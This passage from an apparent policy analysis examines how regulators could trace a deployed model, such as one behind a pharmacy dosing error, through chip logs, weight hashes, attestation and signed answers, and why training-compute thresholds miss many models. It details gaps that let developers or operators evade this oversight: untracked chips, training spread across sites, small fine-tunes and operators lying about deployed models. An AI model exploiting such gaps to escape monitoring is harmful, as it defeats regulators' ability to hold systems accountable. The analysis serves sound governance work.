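That may be accurate enough to track a company's priorities, but not to find an undeclared model. If 6% of a year's work on 100,000 H100s went unexplained, that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or 7.6 × 10²⁵ at 40% of full speed, and either is plenty to train a very capable model.

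Companies have begun to publish some of these figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its computing power. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. Unlike the public, these evaluators could compare the published totals with the underlying logs.

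### How feasible the pieces are

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, argues that compute governance concentrates on training and neglects inference. In a September 2026 taxonomy, he rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or controlling AI during inference. The table shows the mechanisms most relevant to identifying a deployed model.

| Mechanism | Rating | Main vendors offering it, out of three |
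|---|---|---|
| Counting the computing used by each request | Currently deployable | 3 |
| Identifying customers and tracing requests | Currently deployable | 3 |
| Classifying work from a model's internal activity | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | 0 |
| Attesting that a protected environment ran the model | Near-term, about 2 to 3 years | 1 |
| A hardware-backed certificate for each answer | Requires research, about 5 to 10 years | 0 |
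| Zero-knowledge proof of each answer | Requires research, about 5 to 10 years | 0 |
| Monitoring energy and cost for each request | Speculative | 0 |

Ansari examined three vendors, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and looked more briefly at Amazon's service. One of the three partly offers attestation, on infrastructure customers can rent, but none offers it through the interface that delivers the model's answers.

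Of the 20 mechanisms, 15 are rated as currently deployable. This rating means only that a major company sells the underlying technology, not that a regulator could rely on the result. Most of the 15 measure usage, restrict access or filter outputs, while the methods that could prove which model produced a response have lower ratings.

The rating for certificates looks too pessimistic if you count smaller providers, since Phala already sells signed answers. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement. A second rater assessed seven of the mechanisms, gave five of them the same rating and was more cautious about the other two.

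Ansari then asks how well each mechanism works against different opponents, including a service operator that lies about which model it has deployed. Against an operator with the resources of a state, 17 of the 20 mechanisms are inadequate, and the other three, including attestation, give only partial protection. The drug-information company is a much weaker opponent than a state, but most mechanisms still depend on the operator's cooperation.

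### The full chain in the pharmacy case

In the best case, the investigator would start with the pharmacist's saved answer. Its signature would identify model c41f, and the server's attestation would show that the server had loaded those weights. The company's signed statements would trace c41f to the fine-tuned model 9b07, and then to the open-weight base model e230. The base developer's training transcript would link e230 to the logs on the chips that trained it. If the tenfold error came from the base model, that last link could show whether the developer had truthfully described its training data.

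No company could produce this whole chain today. The table shows how far each join has got.

| Join | Standard | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Chip log to training record | None | Shavit's design, and experiments by Choi and colleagues on checking the training record |
| Training record to a hash of the weights | in-toto and SLSA for the record, OMS for the signed hashes | Usable tools, although the base model's hash is optional, and the Atlas prototype |
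| Hash of the weights to the running service | No common format | Commercial services such as Tinfoil's |
| Running service to the signed answer | Internet-Drafts, which are not agreed standards | Commercial signing such as Phala's |
| All these records to a complete list of chips | None | Designs for a chip directory |

Content Credentials do not fill the gap at the output end, since they usually identify the model only by name.

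Even when investigators have both a model's signature and a chip's log, the hashes in them may not match. An OMS signature covers the files in a model's folder, while the chips Shavit proposes would hash whichever piece of the model was in their memory, so the two hashes could differ even if they came from the same model. To link them, the company would have to supply the piece of the weights that the chip hashed, and the investigator would have to confirm that it belonged to the signed model. No current standard describes how to do this.

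The same chip logs could in principle help identify a running model. Shavit notes that inspectors could verify weights in a chip's memory during inference in much the same way. But the snapshots would be too infrequent to identify the model behind a single answer. If the assistant ran on eight chips, and each took a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance of any snapshot on 3 June would be about 55%, and that snapshot would probably be hours away from 10:14. Attestation of every server is a much better way to answer the investigator's question, but chip logs are better for finding undeclared models.

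### What chip counts would miss

The oldest objection is that some chips are untracked. Shavit pointed out in 2023 that customers had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to find some of them. Inspectors could therefore miss training runs small enough to be done on these chips. By his figures, a few hundred untracked H100s could carry out a run of 10²⁵ operations in a year. New chips will gradually make the old ones less important, but better training methods will let the old chips do more.

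A developer, or several working together, might also spread training over many sites. Inspectors who audited only one owner would then see only a small part of the run. Shavit proposes sampling chips everywhere as if they had a single owner, but this needs far more inspections and is practical only for the largest runs. Ansari is more worried, because newer methods need less communication between sites, so each site can look like an ordinary data centre. Inspecting chips directly should work better than looking for unusually large facilities, but only if the chip directory is complete.

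AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling. Inspectors had no simple way to tell a training run from an exempt calculation, so Shavit accepted that some chips would have to run without logging. His guarantee therefore covers only the chips that the developer lets inspectors monitor.

Small models are the biggest gap for accountability. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token of text. If the pharmacy company fine-tuned a model with 70 billion weights on ten million tokens, it would need about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one H100 at full speed could do in about 70 minutes. The job is more than two million times smaller than a run of 10²⁵ operations, and a snapshot would have only about a 0.5% chance of catching it, even though this step could have introduced the dosing error.

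Counting large training runs does not locate copies of a finished model. Anyone who has the weights can copy them and may be able to run them on consumer hardware. Shavit argues that exhaustive enforcement on such hardware would mean surveilling people's personal computers, which he rejects on ethical grounds. An overseer who wants to know which pharmacies and hospitals run model c41f would still need a register, customer records or a direct search.

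Confidentiality is easier to protect during training than during use. In Shavit's scheme, the developer first gives inspectors only hashes of its transcripts. It supplies the real data later inside a "trusted cluster", a set of computers that both sides trust, with no outside connection. The inspectors learn whether the run followed the rules without seeing the data. Monitoring individual answers is more intrusive, as Ansari notes, but cloud providers could measure how much computing the assistant uses without storing what pharmacists ask.

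The scheme also burdens the developer, who loses time whenever a chip pauses for a snapshot and has to store the transcripts and help rerun parts of the training. For a model with a trillion weights, 1,000 intermediate copies would fill about two petabytes. The developer would also need transcripts for small runs on the chips that inspectors sample, because the inspectors can't otherwise tell a small run from a piece of a large one. Shavit argues that developers would accept an overhead of 1% much more easily than one of 20%, but he does not show that the finished system would achieve the lower figure.

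### Training-compute thresholds

Most rules based on computing power use a fixed number of operations to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model using 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the reporting rule in a since-revoked US executive order. A threshold is easy to state in advance, and it exempts almost everyone who trains small models.

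On 4 December 2026, Anthropic published evidence that the higher number no longer separates the strongest models from the rest. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took considerably fewer. These counts include the later stages of training, according to a clarification cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

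A rule based only on whether a model's training used more than 10²⁶ operations would therefore miss most of that year's Claude models. The developer may still have duties under SB 53 if any of its other models exceeds that threshold, but the models below it would not count as frontier models. A threshold of 10²⁵ would cover more of them, but Kaplan's statement does not show how many because it gives only an upper limit for most of the models.

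Four days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had criticised a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued that it was about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations behind leading models, and that the costs would fall on smaller developers. Most of the 2026 Claude models are within a factor of ten of the threshold, which weakens his first argument, but smaller developers would still face compliance costs.

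Lowering a threshold also makes it harder to enforce. Under Shavit's assumptions, with 100,000 H100s, finding a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 75 inspections a year, while finding one of 10²⁵ takes about 760. The lower threshold would also need regular revision, because Ansari estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given capability falls by roughly a factor of three a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 2028. Developers can also make a model more capable after training by letting it use more computation on each answer, which training thresholds don't cover.

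Forum users disagreed about how much this damages international agreements. backslashN called it "really bad news" for plans to verify compliance by monitoring computing power, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models but leaves open the possibility that the strongest ones used more. He thought the damage depends on how much computing power the dangerous capabilities need. He estimated that even with the latest methods, matching one of Anthropic's top models would still take about 10²⁶ operations, though he was guessing at the original figure. If he is right, monitoring large clusters would still work for the most capable models, but for a shorter time than its designers hoped.

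Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to set limits by pretraining loss instead. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower loss means a stronger model. It tracks capability more closely than a count of operations because it also reflects improvements in method. However, it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve science problems. Kaplan lists this independence from later training among the measure's basic features.

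Another disadvantage of loss is that inspectors can measure it only if they know that a model exists and can run it, whereas they can count chips without the developer's help, at least in principle. A limit based on loss would apply to the models that a company declares, but finding undeclared models would still depend on records of chips. Neither measure would identify DoseChart, which is far too small for any of these thresholds.
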